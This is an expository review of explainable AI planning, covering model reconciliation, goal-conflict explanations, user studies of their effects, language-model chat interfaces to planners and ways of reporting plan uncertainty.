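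Krarup and colleagues recommend keeping explanations minimal, but the study only weakly supports this. Of the 151 explanations that mentioned a removable detail, 71 mentioned just one, a share not significantly different from half. The study also shows how people write explanations, not which explanations help an operator judge a plan. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues have since used the results to guide the search for abstractions, which was unguided in the 2024 version.

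### When operator and planner hold different models

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the operator is missing a fact. Suppose the operator does not know about the bridge's weight limit and thinks truck B could finish all the deliveries in 9 hours. The 10-hour plan then looks wasteful. The operator also wrongly believes the depot closes at 18:00 instead of 20:00, but this does not affect which plan is best.

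Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats an explanation as a correction to the operator's model. The software compares the planner's model with its own estimate of what the operator believes. It then looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the planner's plan optimal in the operator's eyes:

corrected model = (operator's model + facts to add) − facts to withdraw

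Here it would mention the weight limit and leave out the closing time. This keeps the explanation short, but the operator still believes the depot closes at 18:00, which could matter for the next plan.

The method needs an estimate of the operator's beliefs, which is hard to obtain in practice. Some versions produce an explanation that works for a range of possible beliefs. Krarup and colleagues' replanning method needs no such estimate, since the operator's questions show what the operator finds surprising.

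*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) studied how best to present these corrections. The researchers recruited 200 people online and gave each a description of a small delivery problem that contained a deliberate error. Half read that aircraft could fly between any two locations, when they could fly only between hubs. The other half read the wrong starting place for the package. Participants had to make a plan that worked under the faulty description, and the researchers analysed the 169 who did so and passed the attention checks. These participants then received the correction either as text alone or with VizXP, which adds a map of the objects and a diagram of what each action requires.

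| Result | VizXP | Text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the explanation answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
| Participants who then corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to correct it, in seconds | 203 | 251 | 0.48 |

The pictures improved comprehension, but the study found no clear effect on the plans. About a third of participants failed to correct their plan even after being given an explanation of what was wrong. Eleven of these had answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues attributed their failures to typing errors, though a person can also understand a correction without seeing which steps of a plan it affects.

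The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much model reconciliation itself helps. The method's hardest task is identifying exactly what to correct, but the researchers had planted the false belief, so the software already had that information. The planner's model was also right every time.

### An answer about the model, not the world

Checking the second plan against the original model shows that the plan is valid in that model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose that engineers have strengthened the bridge and lifted the weight limit, but nobody has updated the planner. The software will still report that truck B takes 3 hours longer, and abstraction will still identify the weight limit as the reason. Both answers will be wrong because they rely on the outdated model.

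An operator who has heard about the repairs is more likely to notice the mistake if the display gives a reason and not just "three more hours", as with the rover's overheated drill. None of these studies tested that advantage, because none gave participants a planner whose model was wrong. Model reconciliation could make matters worse, because if the operator rightly believes that truck B can cross, the software will treat that belief as an error and try to correct it.

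Asking more questions would not fix the model either, because a constraint can only rule plans out. An operator can use one to keep truck A off a flooded bridge, but someone has to change the model before truck B can be sent over a bridge that the model closes to it.

Krarup and colleagues' method also requires the operator and the planner to share names for actions, objects and facts. If the model contains nothing about brakes, an operator who knows that truck A's brakes are worn can forbid the truck but cannot ask whether the planner took the brakes into account. An operator who does not know about the brakes may ask "why not truck B?", learn that using truck B would take 3 hours longer, and trust the plan more because the planner compared it with an alternative, even though the planner left brakes out of both plans.

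## Showing which goals cannot be met together

When an operator asks why the planner left out a goal, the system can show a second plan that includes it, but that plan may leave out something else unnecessarily. Suppose the rover's operator asks why there is no photograph of the ridge, and the second plan includes the photograph but no sample. The operator still cannot tell whether another plan would include both. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) proposes an answer that holds for every possible plan. For the rover, the answer would be that no plan can include both the photograph and the sample while also sending the data and keeping the battery reserve.

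### Conflict sets and correction sets

The photograph and the sample form a minimal conflict set, a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the others achievable. Researchers call it a minimal unsolvable subset (MUS) or minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS). A minimal correction set (MCS) is a group of goals whose removal makes all the operator's other goals achievable together, but restoring any one of the removed goals would make that impossible again. In both definitions, a plan must also achieve the hard goals and meet the constraints.

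Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, and the parent only has time for one. The only minimal conflict set is therefore {cooking, match}. Giving up either goal resolves the conflict, so the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}. Shopping is in none of these sets because it conflicts with neither of the other goals.

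Now suppose one child also has a music lesson, which clashes with the match but not with cooking.

| The parent's goals | Minimal conflict sets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, cooking, match | {cooking, match} | {cooking} and {match} |
| Shopping, cooking, match, lesson | {cooking, match} and {lesson, match} | {match} and {cooking, lesson} |

The correction sets follow from the conflict sets. If a selection of goals has no plan, we can remove goals one at a time until removing any other would leave a selection that has a plan. The remaining goals form a minimal conflict set. So every impossible selection contains a conflict set, and a selection is achievable exactly when it contains none, assuming that the hard goals alone have a plan. To make an impossible selection achievable, the parent must remove at least one goal from every conflict set in it, and doing so is enough.

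A hitting set contains at least one member of each of several other sets. It is minimal if removing any member means it is no longer a hitting set. The minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

A correction set is minimal if the parent could not keep any of the goals in it along with all the goals outside it, so minimal sets can differ in size. In the second row of the table, {match} has one goal and {cooking, lesson} has two, but both are minimal. If the match matters more to the parent than dinner and the lesson together, the larger correction set is the better choice.

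### Answering questions from the stored sets

Once the software has computed these sets, it can look up the answers to many questions in them instead of running the planner again. Suppose the parent's current plan includes shopping, cooking and the lesson but not the match.

| Question | What the software looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there no plan? (after the parent enforces all four goals) | Conflict sets within the enforced goals | The match clashes with cooking and also with the lesson |
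| Why is the match not in the plan? | Conflict sets that contain only the match and goals the plan achieves | The match clashes with cooking and also with the lesson |
| What must I give up for the match? | Correction sets that do not contain the match | Cooking and the lesson |

Fouilhé and colleagues give formulas for the last two answers. Let Q be the goals in the question, A the goals the current plan achieves, and M the goals it misses.

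why not Q = all sets C − Q, where C is a conflict set and C ⊆ A ∪ Q

what to give up for Q = all sets R − M, where R is a correction set and R ∩ Q = ∅

In both cases, the software then discards any set that contains another set in the list. For the match, the first formula gives {cooking} and {lesson}, and the second gives {cooking, lesson}.

Each set in the first list is a separate obstacle, and the parent has to deal with all of them by giving up one goal from each. Any set in the second list is a complete solution, so the parent only has to choose one.

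Sometimes the first formula gives no sets, which means the plan could include the goal without giving up any others. This can happen because the planner only has to achieve the enforced goals. The tool then shows the operator that the goal is possible after all. If the goals in the question conflict with each other, the formula gives the empty set, and giving up other goals will not help.

### Computing the sets

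Eifler and colleagues describe two ways of finding the conflict sets. Systematic weakening starts with all the soft goals and runs a planner to check whether any plan achieves them all. If not, it removes one goal at a time and tests each smaller selection the same way. A selection is a minimal conflict set if no plan achieves all its goals, but removing any one goal makes the rest achievable together.

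For shopping, cooking and the match, this takes six planner runs. The full selection has no plan, so the software tests the three pairs. Only {cooking, match} fails, so it then tests cooking alone and the match alone. Each has a plan, so {cooking, match} is a minimal conflict set. Systematic strengthening instead starts with no soft goals and adds them one by one. It suits problems in which only a few goals can be met together.

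In the worst case, the number of selections either method has to test doubles with each added goal. Fourteen goals have 16,384 possible selections, and 20 have more than a million. The number of conflict sets can also grow exponentially. Suppose a rover has 20 tasks that each use the same amount of charge, and only enough charge for nine of them. Each of the 184,756 possible groups of ten tasks is then a minimal conflict set.

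Real problems usually have far fewer, though still more than an operator would want to read. The family-afternoon task that Fouilhé and colleagues used has 19 goals, 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. Eifler and colleagues analysed standard test problems, including one with 3,060 conflict sets in which a robot carries interchangeable balls between rooms. When goals are interchangeable, a single sentence could replace the list. In a version of the card game Freecell with a limited number of moves, the player could finish any two of the four suits but not three, so each of the four possible groups of three suits is a conflict set. Eifler and colleagues suggested that software could detect such patterns and report only that two suits are possible, but they left this for later work.

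Their software had 30 minutes for each of 1,517 problems, all with fewer than 32 goals. The best of its four versions found every conflict set in 1,026 problems when the budget was a quarter of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. When the budget was three-quarters of that cost, the best version did so in only 580, because a larger budget allows more plans to search.

The software can save time by answering only the operator's question. If the operator asks about the match, the software makes it a hard goal and looks for conflicts among the remaining goals, which halves the number of possible selections. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues also introduced faster algorithms in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*.

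Computing goal conflicts exactly is still feasible only for relatively small problems. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (2024), therefore search only some of the possible plans. They start with a policy, a program that has learned which action to take in each situation, and consider only plans that stay close to its choices, for example by departing from them at most three times. This method never treats an impossible combination of goals as possible, but it can report a false conflict when the only plans that meet all the goals lie outside the search. An operator might then give up a goal unnecessarily. The operator can ask for a wider search, which takes longer.

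### Tests with and without explanations

Researchers have mostly used a points game to test whether conflict sets help people choose goals. They give each goal a number of points, called its utility, and ask participants to find an achievable combination of goals with the highest total. Neither the planner nor the explanations use the points.

In Eifler and Hoffmann's 2020 pilot, six planning researchers from one university group played this game with the two-truck delivery task. Each goal was worth one to three points, the highest possible total was 14, and participants had at most ten rounds. Only three of the six could ask why a plan missed a goal.

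The three participants who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 rounds and four questions. The other group averaged 8.5 points when Eifler and Hoffmann excluded a participant who gave up after five rounds, and 7.3 with that participant included. The result is encouraging, but that one early exit accounts for most of the 1.7-point difference between the groups.

In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (2021), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues ran a larger test with three tasks and participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

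| Task | Soft goals | Conflict sets | Why goals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: two trucks deliver five packages | 15 | 37 | Limited fuel |
| Parent's Afternoon: a parent drives the family to activities and does the shopping | 13 | 25 | Opening and pick-up times |
| Rovers: a Mars rover collects and sends data | 14 | 102 | Limited power and storage, and time windows |

Forty people did each task, 20 with explanations and 20 without. Each received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50, depending on their best score. The group with explanations did better in Parent's Afternoon, where the gap was largest. In Transport, its average score was higher only after the first 12 minutes. In Rovers, it was ahead only for the first 21 minutes, and both groups ended at about 80% of the maximum.

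Many participants stopped after reaching 60% of the maximum, which earned the first bonus. The researchers compared the best score each person had reached so far, so a higher final average could reflect more persistence as well as a better understanding of the conflicts.

The choice of whom to exclude also favoured the explanations. The researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, which removed 11 of its 50 members. They excluded two of the 36 people in the other group, for not completing the task properly. People who never ask a question may be less motivated, and similar people in the other group stayed in the analysis. Nobody was excluded in Parent's Afternoon, but 14 of the 20 people who had explanations there had already taken part in Transport, where most of the exclusions happened.

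Participants' comments showed that the wording of the answers left three people unsure whether including a goal meant giving up one of the goals listed in a conflict or all of them. Eifler and colleagues reply that it rules out all of them, which is true only in the sense that they cannot all be kept. Because the conflict set is minimal, giving up any one of them resolves the conflict, and someone who gave up all of them would lose points unnecessarily.

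Other participants wanted to know why the goals clashed. One asked, "why are so many goals incompatible with taking grandma shopping?" Eifler et al. later addressed such questions in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations* by finding the smallest change to a constraint, such as a deadline, that would remove the conflict. For the parent, the answer might be that cooking and the match would both fit if dinner were an hour later, which the parent may know is possible.

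*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 100 people per task, 50 with explanations and 50 without. The tasks and payments were the same as in the 2021 study. The paper does not say whether the 100 include the earlier 40, so the 2022 study may not be an independent replication. The average score was higher with explanations in all three tasks throughout the 30 minutes, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

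| p-value for the difference in average score | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In Transport, both groups made similar progress at first, but people without explanations slowed down sooner. In Rovers, people with explanations progressed faster early on, but the others later caught up. Participants who had explanations rated them about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, including Rovers, where the explanations had no significant effect on participants' scores.

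The study used the same one-sided exclusion rule as in 2021, but it still provides the best evidence that conflict explanations help people find good combinations of goals, at least in two of the three tasks.

### Participants who had used the tool before

About three-quarters of the participants in the 2022 study did at least two tasks, and half did all three. They stayed in the same group each time. The Rovers task came last, so the researchers could compare people who already knew the tool with people who were new to it.

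Among participants who received explanations, those who had used the tool before scored higher in the Rovers task. The difference in median scores was significant after 18 minutes (p = 0.04) and 30 minutes (p = 0.02). Eifler and colleagues concluded that experience with the tool matters in a task this complex.

It is less clear that experience makes the explanations more useful. The gap between those with and without explanations was wider among returning participants than among all participants, but it was not significant at any of the three times reported (p = 0.17, 0.50 and 0.40 for the averages). Among participants without explanations in 2021, returning ones also did better than new ones, so some of the benefit of experience came from knowing how to use the tool.

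Returning participants may also have been better at such tasks from the start, because Schmalz, Groß and colleagues invited back only people who had made meaningful progress the first time (*Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, 2026). A fairer test would give randomly chosen people practice before comparing them with beginners.

### Removing the plans and adding a picture

Schmalz and colleagues avoided this problem by having every participant do all three tasks in one session, after an instructional video and a small practice task. There were three groups of 30 people, and all of them received conflict explanations. One group used the 2022 version of the tool. Another used a version that no longer computed a plan in each round. The third used a version that still computed the plans but showed the conflicts as a picture instead of a text list.

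The researchers removed the plans because computing one took 25 seconds on average and sometimes five minutes. The earlier tool showed participants only whether a plan existed and which goals it achieved, not its steps. The tool can now determine whether a plan exists by checking the stored conflict sets, which takes a few seconds. However, participants no longer learn about extra goals that a plan happens to achieve.

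The paper states the check incorrectly. It says that the enforced goals are achievable exactly when they form part of some larger minimal conflict set. In the example with shopping, cooking and the match, this would make shopping impossible, because shopping is not part of {cooking, match}. The correct condition is that the enforced goals contain no minimal conflict set:

G_enf is achievable ⇔ there is no minimal conflict set C with C ⊆ G_enf

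The mistake is probably only in the text, since a tool that followed the printed condition would have rejected many achievable selections.

The picture has a row for each goal and a column for each conflict set, with dots marking the goals in each set. A bar chart shows how many conflict sets each goal belongs to, and a shaded grid shows how often each pair of goals appears in the same set. With the parent's four goals, the match would have a bar of height two, cooking and the lesson would each have a bar of height one, and shopping would have no bar. The parent could see at once that the match causes every conflict.

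Participants had 20 minutes for each task. The researchers compared the two new versions with the original in each of the three tasks, leaving out people who had asked fewer than two questions in that task. This left 26 to 30 people per group. Scores differed significantly in only one comparison, which favoured the original tool over the version without plans. From 12 minutes onwards, its p-values were at most 0.025.

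The paper reports this difference for Parent's Afternoon in the passage with the p-values, but for Transport in two other passages. Those two passages explain it by saying that the extra goals achieved by chance were more useful in Transport. In either case, the difference could be due to chance. With six independent comparisons, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about one in four even if the versions are equally good.

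Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage when people have conflict explanations. The evidence is weak, because with groups of about 30 a moderate benefit could easily go undetected, and the only significant difference favoured having plans. The study also did not test whether seeing a plan's steps helps, since no group saw them. A mission scientist might see from a timetable that a measurement comes too late in the day, which a list of achieved goals would not show.

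The picture made no discernible difference to scores. In the questionnaire, people who had it rated the answers about why a goal was missing higher than one of the other groups did, but this was the only significant difference among the questions. Schmalz and colleagues suggest that participants may not have fully understood the picture, or that the tasks were too small to need it. They now want to let users select goals by clicking on the picture, so that users can see how each choice changes the conflicts.

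### Assigned points and real preferences

In all of these studies, software could have done the participants' task. Once every goal has a fixed number of points, the best selection leaves out the correction set with the lowest total. For example, Fouilhé and colleagues assign 3 points to the match, 2 to cooking and 1 to shopping. Giving up cooking loses 2 points and giving up the match loses 3, so the parent should keep the match and go shopping, for a total of 4.

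Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledged that assigning points contradicts the reason for their method, which is that operators often cannot express their preferences as numbers. They used points because participants with no stake in a delivery problem would otherwise have no reason to prefer one goal to another. The points also gave them a common measure of success. Participants had to understand how the goals conflicted to score well, so the scores are reasonable evidence of whether explanations improve that understanding.

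These results do not show whether explanations help people decide what they want. A scientist who learns that one photograph rules out four other measurements might decide that the photograph is not worth it. Planning in rounds is supposed to encourage this kind of change. In the points game, however, the photograph keeps its original value, and giving it up counts as a mistake if the total falls. The game also cannot show whether an operator would still be happy with the choice the next day.

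Experts could benefit either more or less from the explanations than the paid participants did. They may already know the main conflicts in their field, so the explanations might add less. But they also face larger problems and have more time to learn the tool. Many of the paid participants were still working out the basic rules. In 2021, 13 people without explanations asked for clarification of what the model allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. This was the most common request in that group. An experienced dispatcher would know the answer for their own trucks, but might still need to ask whether the planner's model allows it.

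Eifler and Hoffmann suggested testing the method with students choosing their own courses for the next term, because the students would have real preferences. The later studies used Parent's Afternoon instead. Its activities were familiar to most participants, but the researchers still decided how much each one was worth.

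## Asking the planner questions in ordinary language

In the conflict-set studies described above, people picked questions from a fixed set and usually received a list of goals. Fouilhé and colleagues added a chat window. A language model translates the user's question into a formal query, a conventional solver computes the answer from the conflict and correction sets, and the language model then puts the answer into words.

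### One question from start to finish

For example, a parent has time to cook dinner or go to the match, but not both. The current plan includes shopping and the match. The parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. The question translator, a language model, receives the question and lists of the goals that the parent has enforced, that the plan achieves and that it misses. It chooses a question type, here "how", and matches the topic to a goal, here cooking.
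2. The chat window shows the parent how it has interpreted the question.
3. The solver looks through the correction sets, {cooking} and {match}. It discards {cooking}, because the parent wants to keep that goal, and returns {match}.
4. The explanation translator, also a language model, receives the original question, its formal version and the relevant conflict and correction sets. It writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

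Fouilhé and colleagues based the question types on interviews with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If no plan exists, users can ask why, or how to make one possible. If a plan exists, they can ask why it misses a goal, what would happen if they enforced that goal, whether the goal is possible, or how to achieve it.

The system also uses language models for two other tasks. A goal translator turns new requests into logical formulas. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), which means the kid is never at the store. A question suggester offers up to three questions as buttons. The researchers added it after people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. All four tasks use GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions for each.

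The question translator answers general questions itself, such as "Which questions can I ask?", and sends follow-up questions straight to the explanation translator, so neither kind reaches the solver.

### What each stage can get wrong

| Stage | Possible mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Question translator | Treats "How can I cook dinner?" as "Can I cook dinner?" | The answer is no, because a "can" question assumes that the parent will keep everything already in the plan |
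| Goal translator | Bans the kids from the store only at the end of the plan | The plan may take them there and bring them home again |
| Solver | Uses an outdated model of the day | The computation is correct but starts from wrong facts |
| Explanation translator | Writes "or" where the solver's result means "and" | The parent gives up too little |

Showing users how the system interpreted their request helps them catch translation mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks to deliver package 2 before package 0, and the system restates this as a rule that package 0 must not reach Lopez until package 2 has reached Jones. A user who had other destinations in mind could then object.

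The final wording has no such check. In the earlier example with the music lesson, the parent must give up both cooking and the lesson to fit in the match. The explanation translator could wrongly write "You'd need to skip cooking or the lesson," which sounds just as plausible. This mistake is easy to make because the translator receives both conflict sets and correction sets, and "or" would be right for a conflict set. The model may also leave out an obstacle when shortening a long list. It is instructed to use only the sets supplied, and the software forces its output into a fixed format, but neither guarantees that the sentence is true.

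The parent would discover this mistake in the next round, when the planner found no plan that included both the match and the lesson. But if the chat window wrongly reported that dinner was impossible, the parent might drop dinner and never find out about the mistake.

Follow-up questions carry an extra risk because the language model does some of the reasoning. Eifler and Fouilhé's *IPEXCO* includes a sample conversation about three conflicts. The user asks whether one goal appears in all of them, and the model correctly names the delivery of grandma's groceries. The user then asks whether dropping that goal would be enough, and the model says yes. This is correct because every conflict set would lose a member. But the model worked it out from the text of the conversation, which would be harder with dozens of conflicts. The software could check such a claim against the stored conflict sets.

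### Free language against fixed questions

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the chat window on 131 people from Prolific, using the points game. Sixty-six could type questions or click on suggested ones. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers built from sentence templates. After a video and a practice task, everyone had 15 minutes for the family-afternoon task, which had 19 goals and 224 conflict sets. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone worked with the same goals.

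| Result | Free language | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time, in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant. Given how widely scores varied, the true effect of free language probably lies between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 1.8, so a large benefit in this task is unlikely.

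The free-language group asked half as many questions but obtained more information, because one question could lead to several solver queries. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?" makes the software query the solver once for each remaining goal. On average, each person's 11.4 questions amounted to 41.7 queries.

People with the chat window also rated it more highly. The difference was significant for the two questions about whether the explanations helped them improve the plan and made the task less difficult. Free language may not be the only reason, because this group picked 61.7% of its questions from suggestions that the template group did not have. A menu with good suggestions might have received similar ratings.

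The researchers tested the question translator by reviewing 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. It identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91 of them. In most of the failures, it asked for an unnecessary clarification or sent a question to the explanation translator when the solver should have answered it.

The translator may have been less than 91% accurate on typed questions, because the suggested questions were already worded to fit the system. If the sample had the same mix of typed and suggested questions as the whole study, and all nine mistakes involved typed questions, the translator got about 76% of the typed questions right.

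Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the worded answers were correct, which they considered outside the scope of their paper. The 91% therefore covers only the first stage, and the study does not show how often the answers participants read matched what the solver had computed.

### Did asking more questions help?

In the free-language group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007). The template group showed no significant correlation (r = −0.16). Fouilhé and colleagues think this suggests that the chat window helps people more when they engage with it, and they suspect that experts would benefit more than their participants did.

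But participants decided for themselves how many questions to ask. Someone keen to earn the bonus might ask more questions and try more combinations of goals, and so score higher even if the answers were useless. People who already understand the conflicts may also find it easier to think of the next question. Counting questions per round instead of in total still gives a positive correlation (r = 0.25, p = 0.04), but it does not control for differences in motivation or ability.

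The lack of a correlation in the template group doesn't show whether asking more questions improves scores either. Those participants had to ask about each goal separately, so they could have asked many questions because they were methodical or because they were lost. The free-language group made almost twice as many queries but was not clearly ahead, which suggests that extra answers don't strongly improve scores. A better test would randomly limit people to either five or twenty questions and compare their scores.

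### A chat window when the system is wrong

The solver's results in the points game were correct for the task, so the game could not show whether a chat window makes people overlook a system's mistakes. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their system is a classifier that detects cyberattacks on drones, but its chat window works similarly to the planner's. A language model matches the question to an analysis tool, the tool computes a result, and the model summarises it.

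The 57 participants had some experience with AI or machine learning. The researchers divided them evenly into three groups. One group received no explanations, one received a dashboard of charts, and one received a chat window that drew on the same analyses. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, and the researchers recorded the participants' decisions before and after they used the interface. The program was right on 14 alerts and wrong on the other six. It was sometimes confident when wrong and hesitant when right, so participants could not rely on its confidence alone.

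| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Appropriate self-reliance measures how often a participant who was right at first kept that answer when the program was wrong.

On average, people rated the chat window slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), trust (4.23 against 4.20) and understanding (3.78 against 3.68). Yet chat users rarely kept a correct answer when the program disagreed, and their decisions were no more accurate than those of dashboard users. They were 71% accurate, and would have been 70% accurate if they had always agreed with the program. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary made the program's advice easier to accept without checking the data behind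 it.

The evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard is weaker than it looks in the table. The reported significance tests compare all three groups at once, and with 19 people in each group, the gap between 29% with the dashboard and 11% with chat could be due to chance. The test statistic for self-reliance is also several times larger than these averages and their spread should produce with 57 people, possibly because the researchers counted repeated measurements of the same person as independent. The drop from 57% without explanations to 11% with chat is harder to attribute to chance.

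Unlike these participants, a planner's operator can check an answer in the chat window that a set of goals is possible by enforcing those goals and seeing whether the planner finds a plan.

### Why keep a separate solver?

Fouilhé and colleagues justify leaving the computation to a solver by saying that language models cannot reliably carry out complex planning tasks on their own. The latest results in one paper they cite for this, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), suggest otherwise. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models and conventional planners 360 new planning problems and checked every plan from the language models with a separate program. They also tried a version in which random strings replaced all meaningful names.

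| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 is a larger version of the model behind the chat window, so the stated reason holds for the model used, but it no longer describes the best models. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle, without tools or feedback. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved the puzzle in all 960 trials, but only 26.7%, 24.0% and 10.1% of their solutions, respectively, were the shortest possible. On average, Astra used about eight more moves than necessary on puzzles whose shortest solutions averaged 25 moves.

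Explaining a conflict also depends on recognising when no plan exists, and the best models are now good at this too. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 everyday problems in Bangla about appointments, journeys and sharing out supplies. No solution existed for 256 of them, often by a narrow margin. For example, one required 187 units when only 186 were available. GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right answer to 98.7% of all the problems and recognised 99.6% of the impossible ones. The weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 85.1% and 92.2%.

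Developers often choose a cheaper, faster model for a chat window, as Fouilhé and colleagues did, and older models of that kind do much worse. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, and found that these models recognised impossible tasks in only 8.9% of attempts. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements about single actions but barely improved judgements about which goals were reachable.

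There is still a good argument for using a solver, even with the best models. A program can check a proposed plan action by action, but it can't check a claim that no plan exists in the same way, because that claim covers every possible plan. Small error rates also add up. Confirming a minimal conflict set of three goals takes four judgements, one for the three together and one for each pair, so confirming 224 such sets takes 896. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 0.4% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 0.8% of the possible ones impossible. At those rates it would make about six mistakes, and the operator would not know which answers they affected.

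Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models also need large clusters of specialised chips, while conventional planners typically solve problems within seconds on one processor core.

Language models can also help build better solvers. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write heuristics for a conventional search, along with computer-checked proofs that the heuristics never overestimate the remaining cost. The proofs guarantee that any plan the search finds has the lowest possible cost. The system solved 281 problems from a planning competition, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of the same kind. But its proofs do not cover findings that no plan exists, so they could not certify a conflict set.

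## Estimating and displaying a plan's uncertainty

The rover's display in the opening example showed a 30% chance of finishing below the battery reserve. To use that number, an operator has to know which problems the planner included, how it combined them and how closely its earlier estimates matched what happened.

### What a success probability covers

| Source of uncertainty | For the rover | Covered by the success probability? |
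|---|---|---|
| Input data | The gauge reads 14 units, but the true charge may be 13 | Only if the planner works with a range of readings |
| Actions that may fail | Soft sand may raise the energy needed for a drive | Yes |
| A wrong or incomplete model | The drill overheated yesterday, and nobody entered it | No |
| A search that stopped early | A better timetable may exist | No |
| Unclear preferences | The team may want the photograph after all | No |

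A success probability is the chance that a plan will meet its goals and constraints if the model is right. It can account for soft sand, because engineers can enter how often sand slows the rover, but not for the overheated drill, which is missing from the model.

A planner that stops searching early should separately show how much better the best possible plan could be. Suppose it has found a 10-hour plan and proved that no plan takes less than 9 hours. The operator then knows that more searching could save at most an hour, but not whether the 10-hour plan will work. Unclear preferences are another source of uncertainty, since a 95% chance of collecting a sample is little use to a team that has decided it wants a photograph instead.

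Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose reporting these sources separately. Their framework has five indicators: whether the system understood what the user wants, whether its model fits the world, whether its solver is good enough for the task, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how well the system has done on similar tasks. Their example is a delivery vehicle that must avoid a pursuer. The outcome indicator should fall if the user adds a distant stop, and the solver indicator should fall if the solver samples fewer possible futures while choosing a route.

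So far they have worked out detailed calculations only for those two indicators. The indicator for the model is harder to calculate, though a record of past results can help. If plans given a 90% chance of success have succeeded only 70% of the time, something in the model is probably wrong, even if nobody yet knows what.

*Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* (Atoyan, Robert and Duquet, 2011) also covers the operator's own uncertainty. An operator who cannot follow how a system reached its result may distrust it even when it is reliable, and a more accurate probability will not fix that.

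### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the rover has a 0.95 chance of reaching the ridge, a 0.90 chance of drilling successfully and a 0.80 chance of getting back in time. If these chances are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the odds at another, the planner can multiply them:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Small risks add up quickly in long plans. If a plan has ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time.

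NASA Ames (2011) used this method in a planner that finds emergency landing sites for damaged aircraft:

P_leg = (P_stable × P_weather^S)^D

P_route = the product of P_leg over all legs of the route

P_stable is the chance of safely flying one nautical mile in stable flight, and P_weather is the same chance in light weather. S appears to stand for weather severity and D for distance. With invented values of 0.9999 for P_stable, 0.999 for P_weather, 2 for S and 50 for D, the chance of completing the leg is about 0.90. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues list other risk factors, including the approach path, the runway and the emergency facilities at the site.

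Multiplication goes wrong when steps share a cause of failure. Suppose a dust storm blows on one day in five and stops both of the rover's drives, which never fail otherwise. Each drive succeeds with probability 0.8, and multiplying gives 0.64. But on every day without a storm both drives succeed, so the true figure is 0.8. The correct rule is

P(both succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did)

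In the storm example, the second factor is 1. If the two drives always failed on different days, the chance that both succeed would be 0.6. Individual success probabilities of 0.8 are therefore consistent with any joint probability from 0.6 to 0.8, so the planner needs information about how the failures are linked.

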